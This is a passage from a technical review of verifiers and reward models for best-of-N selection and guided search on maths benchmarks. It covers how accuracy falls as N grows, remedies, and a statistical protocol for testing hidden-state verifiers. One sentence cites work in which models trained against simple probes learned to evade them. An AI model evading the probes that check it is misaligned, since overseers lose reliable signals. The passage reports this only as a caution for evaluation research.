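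Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROC-n-reroll*, reach a similar conclusion from the shape of the ROC curve. This curve plots the share of correct traces a verifier accepts against the share of wrong ones it accepts as the cut-off varies. AUROC is the area under the curve, and curves with different shapes can have the same area. They prove that accuracy at high compute generally can't be predicted from accuracy at low compute, and their experiments on GSM8K and MATH-500 support this.

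### Hedging against the top scores

Khalaf and colleagues' remedy, HedgeTune, needs a calibration set of outputs whose true quality is known. It converts the verifier's scores to ranks, estimates how true quality varies with rank, and finds the N at which the selected output's expected true quality stops rising. It can also tune a softer rule that draws one trace with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). This rule uses the same weights as weighted voting, with λ = 1/T. A very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N, and λ = 0 picks uniformly at random.

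One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with the score altered so that, among the top 5%, a higher score meant lower true quality. From about N = 50, the tuned soft rule gave around 10% more true quality than best-of-N. Another experiment used small reward models, which score the quality of a text, trained on preferences from a larger reward model with noise in 25% of the labels. Hedging kept quality at its peak where best-of-N declined. Neither experiment measured true quality by checking answers, so the results illustrate the method more than they predict its value for maths problems.

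Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. It fits two normal distributions to the scores seen so far on a problem, treats the higher-scoring group as the correct traces, and stops sampling once N passes the estimated crossover. In their tests, it improved accuracy and saved samples on problems where best-of-N accuracy was declining, but brought no improvement where accuracy was still rising. The rule depends on the verifier scoring correct traces higher on average, so it could fail badly on an unfamiliar benchmark where wrong traces score higher.

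### How often text verifiers fail this way

Accuracy sometimes declines as the number of candidates grows. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five public tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, responses in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. All six were on the same set of programming problems. One model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at N = 2 and lost 5.9 points by N = 32. Three others lowered accuracy from the start, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points at N = 32. One of these has 340 billion parameters, so using a larger model does not reliably prevent the problem.

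On MATH-500, no reward model that read both question and answer showed a reliable decline in accuracy as the number of answers per problem (N) grew to 256. The only clear decline came when Tulu-3 8B read the answers alone. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower at N = 256. Masking the question but keeping the usual chat format produced no reliable decline, so the change of format may have caused the drop.

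These data also complicate the case against AUROC. Gui and colleagues used two measures to predict where a cap on N would help: how often the top-ranked responses were correct, and ordinary pairwise ranking accuracy. The first predicted this with an AUROC of 0.983 and the second with 0.972, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A verifier can rank well overall and still put wrong responses at the top, and in one of their simulations a verifier with a ranking accuracy of 0.83 still failed. Among real reward models, though, those that put wrong responses at the top were mostly poor at ranking overall.

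Yano and colleagues used far larger pools, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model, drawn from maths, formal proofs and programming. The six reward models they tested scored correct responses higher on average, but the scores of wrong responses often varied more, which is the condition for accuracy to eventually decline as the pool grows. In some settings, accuracy levelled off or fell while oracle accuracy kept rising.

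### Pessimistic selection

The clearest example of accuracy rising and then falling on a maths benchmark comes from *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). Yu, Wu and Block sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and chose among them with a text-based reward model. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers per problem.

Their remedy lowers the scores of unusual answers, on the reasoning that a reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data. They train a small network to predict the reward model's own hidden state when it reads typical answers. A large prediction error on a new answer suggests that the answer is atypical, so they subtract it:

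adjusted score = reward − λ × (prediction error)²

The table gives peak accuracy followed by accuracy at N = 512. The prediction network was trained only on GSM8K, so the other two benchmarks test it on unfamiliar problems.

| Choose by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
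| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty alone beat the reward model on all three benchmarks, although it was trained without correctness labels. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding unusual answers. Majority voting also favours typical answers and needs no extra network, which makes it an important baseline for this method.

The MATH-500 figures peak at 11.5%, which is surprisingly low. In the SWIFT experiments, a Llama-3.2-3B model solved 39% of MATH problems with a single sample. The gap suggests that something went wrong in the prompting or marking, so the GSM8K results are better evidence.

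### Guided search against plain sampling

This selection problem arises at every step when a verifier steers generation. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search over partial solutions with sampling complete ones, using two seven-billion-parameter models and two kinds of text verifier. A PRM judged each step, and an outcome value model estimated the chance that a partial solution would end in the right answer.

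The table shows how many points of oracle accuracy guided search was ahead of or behind plain sampling on MATH with DeepSeekMath 7B. Level 5 problems are the hardest, and the last column shows the results when they were left out of training.

| Verifier and finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, untrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
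| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| PRM, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Guided search beat plain sampling when each method produced one solution but lost to it at 32. On MATH, plain sampling overtook search guided by the value model at four solutions. On GSM8K, search guided by the PRM kept its lead longer but had lost it once each method produced 16 solutions. The losses were mostly larger on harder problems and on levels missing from the training data, where a verifier would be most useful.

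When a search fails, the verifier is usually the cause. Yu, Li and Wang sampled continuations of partial solutions to find out which could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the value model, at some step the search had at least one viable partial solution and kept none, so everything generated afterwards built on the wrong ones. Sampling complete solutions avoids this because a mistake in one attempt doesn't affect the others. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* starts from the same problem, that apparently harmless verifier errors can grow into severe failures during generation.

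The comparison favored guided search in one way, because the search used more compute, generating eight candidates per step for each solution it kept. But it also didn't account for plain sampling's need for some method to pick the right answer from the 32.

### What the hidden-state experiments can reveal

There is little evidence on how hidden-state verifiers perform at large N, because the selection and pruning studies test only a few sample sizes. They don't show where accuracy peaks or whether it falls. Li and Zhu's main results for HSRM use eight traces per problem, and Liang and colleagues' main results for CLUE use 64. By Gui and colleagues' bound, the worst possible flaw in the top 1% of scores could lower accuracy in a best-of-8 test by at most 8 points, and the effect of a moderate flaw would be too small to distinguish from noise.

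SWIFT's best-of-64 accuracy on MATH was 12 to 15 points above that of a single sample, which is some reassurance. In the worked example, the gain had shrunk to 2 points by N = 64, so a flaw of that size probably didn't affect most of SWIFT's problems. But a flaw in one trace per thousand could still be present, because it would affect only about 6% of batches of 64. It would affect about 63% of batches of 1,000.

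Gekhman and colleagues used the largest pool, sampling 1,000 answers to each factual question. A probe choosing among them still did slightly better than majority voting. But short factual answers repeat often, so each question had far fewer than 1,000 distinct candidates, and the result may not carry over to long reasoning traces that are all different.

Other results suggest that the highest-scoring traces do need checking. CLUE's top-ranked trace did worse on AIME than a vote among its top 16, and Subhnil and colleagues' probe often gave high scores to traces ruined by a single step. Neither result shows that accuracy falls as the number of candidates, N, grows. Best-of-N can be less accurate than a vote without getting worse as N grows, and an overrated trace may still score below the highest-scoring correct one.

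ReProbe's beam search lowered accuracy on MATH, but ReProbe tested only one beam size, so its results can't show whether a wider search would have made the drop larger or smaller.

### Selecting from a frozen model and training on the score

In all these selection experiments, the model that writes the traces stays fixed, and its traces are not optimized for the verifier's score. So the share of traces that the verifier overrates stays the same no matter how many the system samples.

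Training a model on the verifier's score can raise that share, though the outcome seems to depend on the method. Wehner and Fritz (2025) found in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* that a probe for toxic text stayed accurate after they used it to choose training examples for a small model, but they ran the experiment only once. They also cite work in which models learned to evade simple probes, so a verifier that is reliable for selection needs a separate test before anyone trains on it.

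Some researchers see hidden states as part of the solution to overoptimisation. In training from human preferences, a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the language model changes. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, especially in deeper layers. Their system, R2M, therefore gives the reward model the language model's current hidden states along with the text, and regularly updates the small part of the reward model that combines the two.

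R2M raised the win rate over ordinary training by 5% to 8% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of dialogue quality, and by about 6% on a summarisation task. But its updates treat the reward model's highest-scoring response as the better one and its lowest-scoring response as the worse one, so they can reinforce the mistake when the reward model overrates a response. The gains were on dialogue and summaries, and the reward model still received the text, so they don't show that a small hidden-state verifier could safely choose among hundreds of maths solutions.

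## How to test a hidden-state verifier against simple baselines

A hidden-state verifier is worth using only if it chooses better than methods that don't need hidden states, given the same traces and the same amount of compute. Most studies so far leave out at least one comparison needed to show this. The test below is for a verifier that picks an answer from N traces, and it includes changes for one that prunes. It requires an open model and a few hundred problems with known answers.

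### Split the problems, then sample once

The first step is to divide the problems into training, validation and test sets, keeping all traces for a problem in the same set. Otherwise a probe can base its predictions on how often the model solved the same problem in the training traces.

Subhnil and colleagues also tried splitting their data by trace, which left 97.6% of the held-out traces sharing a problem with a training trace. For Qwen3-4B, the AUROC hardly changed (0.817 instead of 0.814), but the gap in miss rates between ruined traces and near misses rose from 3.7 to 8.5 percentage points, above the 8-point threshold they had set in advance. A leak can therefore change a conclusion while barely affecting the AUROC. Searching for identical problem texts is also worthwhile, though it misses reworded duplicates.

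The next step is to generate all the traces, for example 256 per problem, before comparing any methods, and to store their text, token probabilities, hidden states and token counts. Every method then chooses from the same traces, so none can score higher just because it happened to get better ones.

The token limit needs to be chosen carefully because a model that runs out of tokens gets marked wrong. In one of Kirin's tests on school-level maths, 60.6% of answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of the readable answers were correct. A probe trained on the labels from the 224-token run would partly learn to predict answer length.

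Attempts without a readable answer can also make selection look easier than it is. On 39 logic questions with both successful and failed attempts, Kirin's probe picked a correct answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only length and format picked a correct answer 35 times, mostly by avoiding the unreadable attempts. The simplest fix is to remove those attempts before any method chooses.

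### Fix the choices before seeing test results

Evaluators should choose the layer, token position, cut-off and main value of N on the validation problems. With 32 layers and ten cut-offs there are 320 combinations, and the best of them on the test set will look good partly by luck. The same applies to tests on new kinds of data. Campos and colleagues, for example, chose each probe's layer using only the original programming language and kept that layer when they changed the language.

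Random seeds and data splits also need to be fixed in advance. Kirin reran one analysis with 31 equally valid ways of dividing the questions for cross-validation. The gain from hidden states varied only between 0.052 and 0.064, but its confidence interval excluded zero in 16 runs and included it in the other 15.

The last thing to set is the margin, the smallest gain that would justify using the verifier, such as the 0.05 in AUROC that Subhnil and colleagues required. With a margin, a test can show that any gain is too small to matter, which is the case when the whole interval lies below the margin. If the interval contains both zero and the margin, the test hasn't settled the question. Bulut set no margin for his main test, so he could report only that he had detected no gain. He did write down his analysis plan beforehand and evaluate the test set only once, which prevents repeating the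 analysis until it shows a gain.

### The baselines

Each baseline tests a different explanation for a good result:

| Baseline | Explanation that beating it rules out |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice among the traces | The score contains nothing about the individual attempt |
| Majority voting at equal cost | Agreement between traces would have been enough |
| Shortest trace | The score only measures length |
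| Highest mean log-probability | The score only reconstructs the model's output confidence |
| Question-only difficulty predictor | A high pooled AUROC comes from recognising hard problems |
| Classifier on text features | Simple features of wording and format would have been enough |
| PRM | A separate model reading the text would have chosen better |
| Random pruner with the same token budget | It doesn't matter which traces the system drops |

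The direction of the length rule should come from the training problems, because wrong traces are longer on some tasks and shorter on others.

Bulut's difficulty predictor used the official difficulty level, the topic, five counts from the problem text and the model's identity. He notes that a probe on the model's hidden states before it starts writing would be a stronger baseline. Both baselines matter only for pooled results and for decisions that compare problems, such as when to abstain.

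A PRM should get the same chance to adapt as the verifier, which means fine-tuning it on the same labelled traces.

A pruning test should let every trace finish and then apply the pruning rule to the stored text. This shows how many of the pruned traces would have been correct, which can't be measured when pruning happens live. The random pruner should act at the same moments as the verifier and leave the same total number of tokens. One random run may be lucky or unlucky, so the test should repeat it perhaps 1,000 times and check where the verifier's result ranks among them.

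### Does the score improve a model that has the cheap features?

This comparison matters most, because beating each baseline separately doesn't show that the verifier adds anything to all of them together. Train one model on the cheap features and a second on the same features plus the hidden-state score. For two traces *i* and *j* of the same problem, one correct and one wrong, a suitable model is

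log-odds that *i* is the correct one = b · (x_i − x_j) + c × (s_i − s_j)

Here x holds the easily computed features of a trace, s is its hidden-state score, and b and c are learned weights. The first model leaves out the second term. Anything that depends only on the problem, including its difficulty, cancels in the subtraction.

The baseline features should include length, mean log-probability, the text features and, for finished traces, the share of other traces that reach the same answer. Including agreement makes the baseline harder to beat. When Kirin gave a baseline the agreement between finished answers, their length and confidence, and facts about the question, adding a probe on the first 48 tokens did not measurably improve decisions about when to abstain.

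Leaving a simple feature out of the baseline can greatly inflate the measured gain from hidden states. On Kirin's second set of logic questions, hidden states raised AUROC by 0.153 over token log-probabilities alone. When the baseline also included six question features, such as prompt length and proof depth, the gain was 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Kirin also changed how the probe combined its inputs, so the extra features may not explain the whole difference.

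That change corrected a mistake that others could easily repeat. Kirin had compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a few simple features, which left the simple features with almost no weight (0.011% in one case) and made the "combined" probe little more than the hidden-state probe. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the simple features afterwards avoids this.

The combining model should also learn from probe scores on problems the probe wasn't trained on. A probe does unusually well on its own training traces, so a combining model trained on those scores would give the probe too much weight. The fix is to train several probes, each with a different part of the training problems left out, and score each part with the probe that didn't see it.

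The last step is to have both models choose an answer for every test problem and count how many each gets right, because a better AUROC may change few choices, as the selection experiments showed.

It is worth checking that the procedure finds no effect when there is none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing two samples from the same model. For a verifier, one can shuffle the scores among the traces of each test problem. This keeps the scores' information about problem difficulty but removes their information about individual attempts, so best-of-N selection should do no better than random choice. If it does, the procedure contains an error.

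### What 30 problems can show

Many of the selection and pruning results come from AIME, which has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a method solves 80% of them, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.073

or about 7 points. A 95% interval extends roughly 14 points either way. *STEPS* (2026), a study of model training unrelated to the STEP pruner, reports an AIME 2024 accuracy of 77.1% with an interval from 62.7% to 89.4%, and doesn't treat differences on AIME alone as significant.

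Comparing two methods on the same problems is more precise than comparing their separate intervals, because both face the same easy and hard problems. CLUE's rise from 56.7% to 70.0% is a rise from 17 problems to 21. The sign test looks only at the problems that one method solves and the other doesn't. If the methods were equally good, each of these would be equally likely to favour either one. The best case for CLUE is that it gained four problems and lost none, and a split that one-sided would occur by chance with probability

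2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

If the verifier gained five problems and lost one, the p-value is 0.22. A net gain of four can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Reaching it takes at least six gains and no losses, which is a rise of 20 percentage points on a set of 30 problems.

Pooling CLUE's results across three models and two years gives only limited evidence that it beats majority voting. Voting among its top 16 traces solved nine more problems in total. The p-value would be 0.004 if it missed none of the problems that majority voting solved, but 0.08 if it gained 15 problems and lost six. Both p-values treat the 180 results as independent, although the three models attempted the same 60 problems.

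### Why more samples don't replace more problems

Sampling 64 answers per problem gives 1,920 answers, but still only 30 problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of error. If V is the variance in the model's success rate between problems, W is the average variance between attempts at one problem, and the model attempts each of n problems K times, then

standard error = √((V + W/K) / n)

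More attempts shrink only the second term. Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V 1/12 and W 1/6. With 30 problems, the standard errors are:

| Attempts per problem | Correct standard error | If every answer counts as independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.1 points | 9.1 points |
| 4 | 6.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 64 | 5.4 points | 1.1 points |
| No limit | 5.3 points | 0 |

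Treating all the answers as independent makes the result with 64 attempts look almost five times as precise as it is. *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark built from recent competitions, calculates its accuracy intervals this way from four answers per question, though it ranks models with a paired test. In reported intervals, the number of problems matters more than the number of answers per problem. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), a base model scored 8.4% on AIME 2026, plus or minus 8.1 points, with 32 answers per problem. On the larger MATH-500, four answers per problem gave an interval of plus or minus 4.4 points.

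The table describes the accuracy of single answers. A verifier or a majority vote turns 64 traces into one answer per problem, so K is 1 for the selected answer, and the standard error at 80% accuracy is still 7.3 points. Voting makes each problem's result less random by making some problems almost always right and others almost always wrong, which moves variance from W to V.

Repeating the whole selection reduces the error from randomness in the answers, but not the error from having few questions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that single-answer accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15% across 20 runs that differed only in their random seed. With 256 stored traces per problem, a researcher can draw many batches of 64, run every method on each batch and average the results for each problem. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that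 in paired comparisons between models, randomness in the answers usually causes more error than the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

### Resampling whole problems

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new data sets from the old one. To respect the structure of the data, it should draw problems:

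1. For each test problem, calculate the verifier's accuracy minus the baseline's, averaged over batches.
2. Draw as many problems as the test set contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Average the differences over the drawn problems.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

Each drawn problem keeps all its traces, including those from other models if the test covers several. The interval then shows how the result might change with a different set of similar problems. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons of this kind.

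With only 30 problems, even this interval is too narrow. If CLUE gained four problems and lost none, the bootstrap interval would run from about 3 to 27 points. It excludes zero because resampling can't produce a loss that isn't in the data, yet the sign test's p-value is 0.125. With six gains and two losses, the interval runs from about −3 to 30 points. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulations to show that, on small sets, both bootstrap intervals and those based on a normal approximation contain the true accuracy less often than they should. For a single accuracy, they recommend Bayesian intervals or Wilson's formula, which gives 39% to 73% for 17 problems solved out of 30 and 52% to 83% for 21. For a comparison on a small set, an exact sign test should accompany the bootstrap.

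The best way to detect small differences between selectors is to test them on more problems. Suppose two selectors disagree on 10% of problems, each chooses once per problem, and one is truly 5 points better. Miller's method implies that a test needs about 300 problems to detect this difference 80% of the time, and about 860 to detect a 3-point difference. Under the same assumptions, MATH-500 can detect a difference of roughly 4 points, while a single AIME can't reliably detect any difference that a verifier is likely to produce.

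### Counting the cost

An equal-cost comparison has to count every token the system generates, including those in traces it later discards. Suppose each of 64 traces would take 10,000 tokens and a pruner ends half of them at the midpoint. The total is

32 × 10,000 + 32 × 5,000 = 480,000 tokens

which would pay for 48 complete traces. The pruner should therefore compete with a majority vote among 48 traces as well as 64.

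A hidden-state probe adds almost nothing to this total, but a PRM has to process every trace. Reading a token takes roughly as much computation as generating one with a model of the same size. A PRM as large as the generating model therefore about doubles the computation for best-of-64, so majority voting can use 128 traces with the same amount of computation. If a PRM with 7.6 billion parameters scores traces from a model with 1.7 billion, majority voting can use about 350.

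Training a verifier also takes compute, which most comparisons leave out. HSRM was trained on 64 attempts at each of 500 school-level problems, or 32,000 traces. If a verifier like that saves the equivalent of 16 traces per problem, it has to handle 2,000 problems to save as many traces as its training used. A new model normally needs a new probe, so the training has to be repeated. The amount of training data varies widely, however, and Campos and colleagues trained their linear probe on 1,024 labelled programs.

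A test should measure latency separately, on the same hardware, and include time spent waiting for memory, which accounted for most of STEP's saving. Token counts are a poor substitute for it because a PRM can read a whole trace at once, while the generating model has to write it token by token. Bulut, who matched budgets by tokens alone, points out that continuing a stored trace can reuse earlier computation that a fresh attempt has to repeat.

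### Results to report

| Result | How to measure it | What to compare it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within-problem AUROC | On test problems with both right and wrong traces, stating how many there are | 0.5, trace length and mean log-probability |
| Gain over cheap features | AUROC and accuracy with and without the hidden-state score | The margin fixed in advance |
| Accuracy against N | At N = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the size of the pool | Majority voting at equal cost |
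| Share of correct traces pruned | From finished traces, with the pruning applied afterwards | The share of wrong traces pruned, and the random pruner |
| Accuracy under a shift | On a benchmark named in advance, with the same probe, layer and cut-off | Majority voting, and a verifier trained on that benchmark |
| Distance to oracle accuracy | (verifier − majority) / (oracle − majority) | 0 for no gain over majority voting, 1 for a perfect choice |

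Every entry needs a confidence interval computed by resampling the problems. The curve of accuracy against N should extend past the N intended for use, because a flaw in the verifier's highest scores may show only when N is large. The last row makes results on different benchmarks easier to compare. For example, in CLUE's AIME tests, voting among the top 16 traces closed 39% of the gap between majority voting and the oracle (nine of 23 problems).

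Recent problems are better for the shift test. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that MathArena found signs that AIME 2024 had leaked into models' training data. If a model has memorized an answer, a probe may learn to detect familiarity instead of good reasoning, and would then do worse on new problems. The February 2026 HMMT set, described in *USA* (2026), lowers that risk for models trained before the competition, but it has only 33 problems, so a useful shift test would have to combine several recent competitions.
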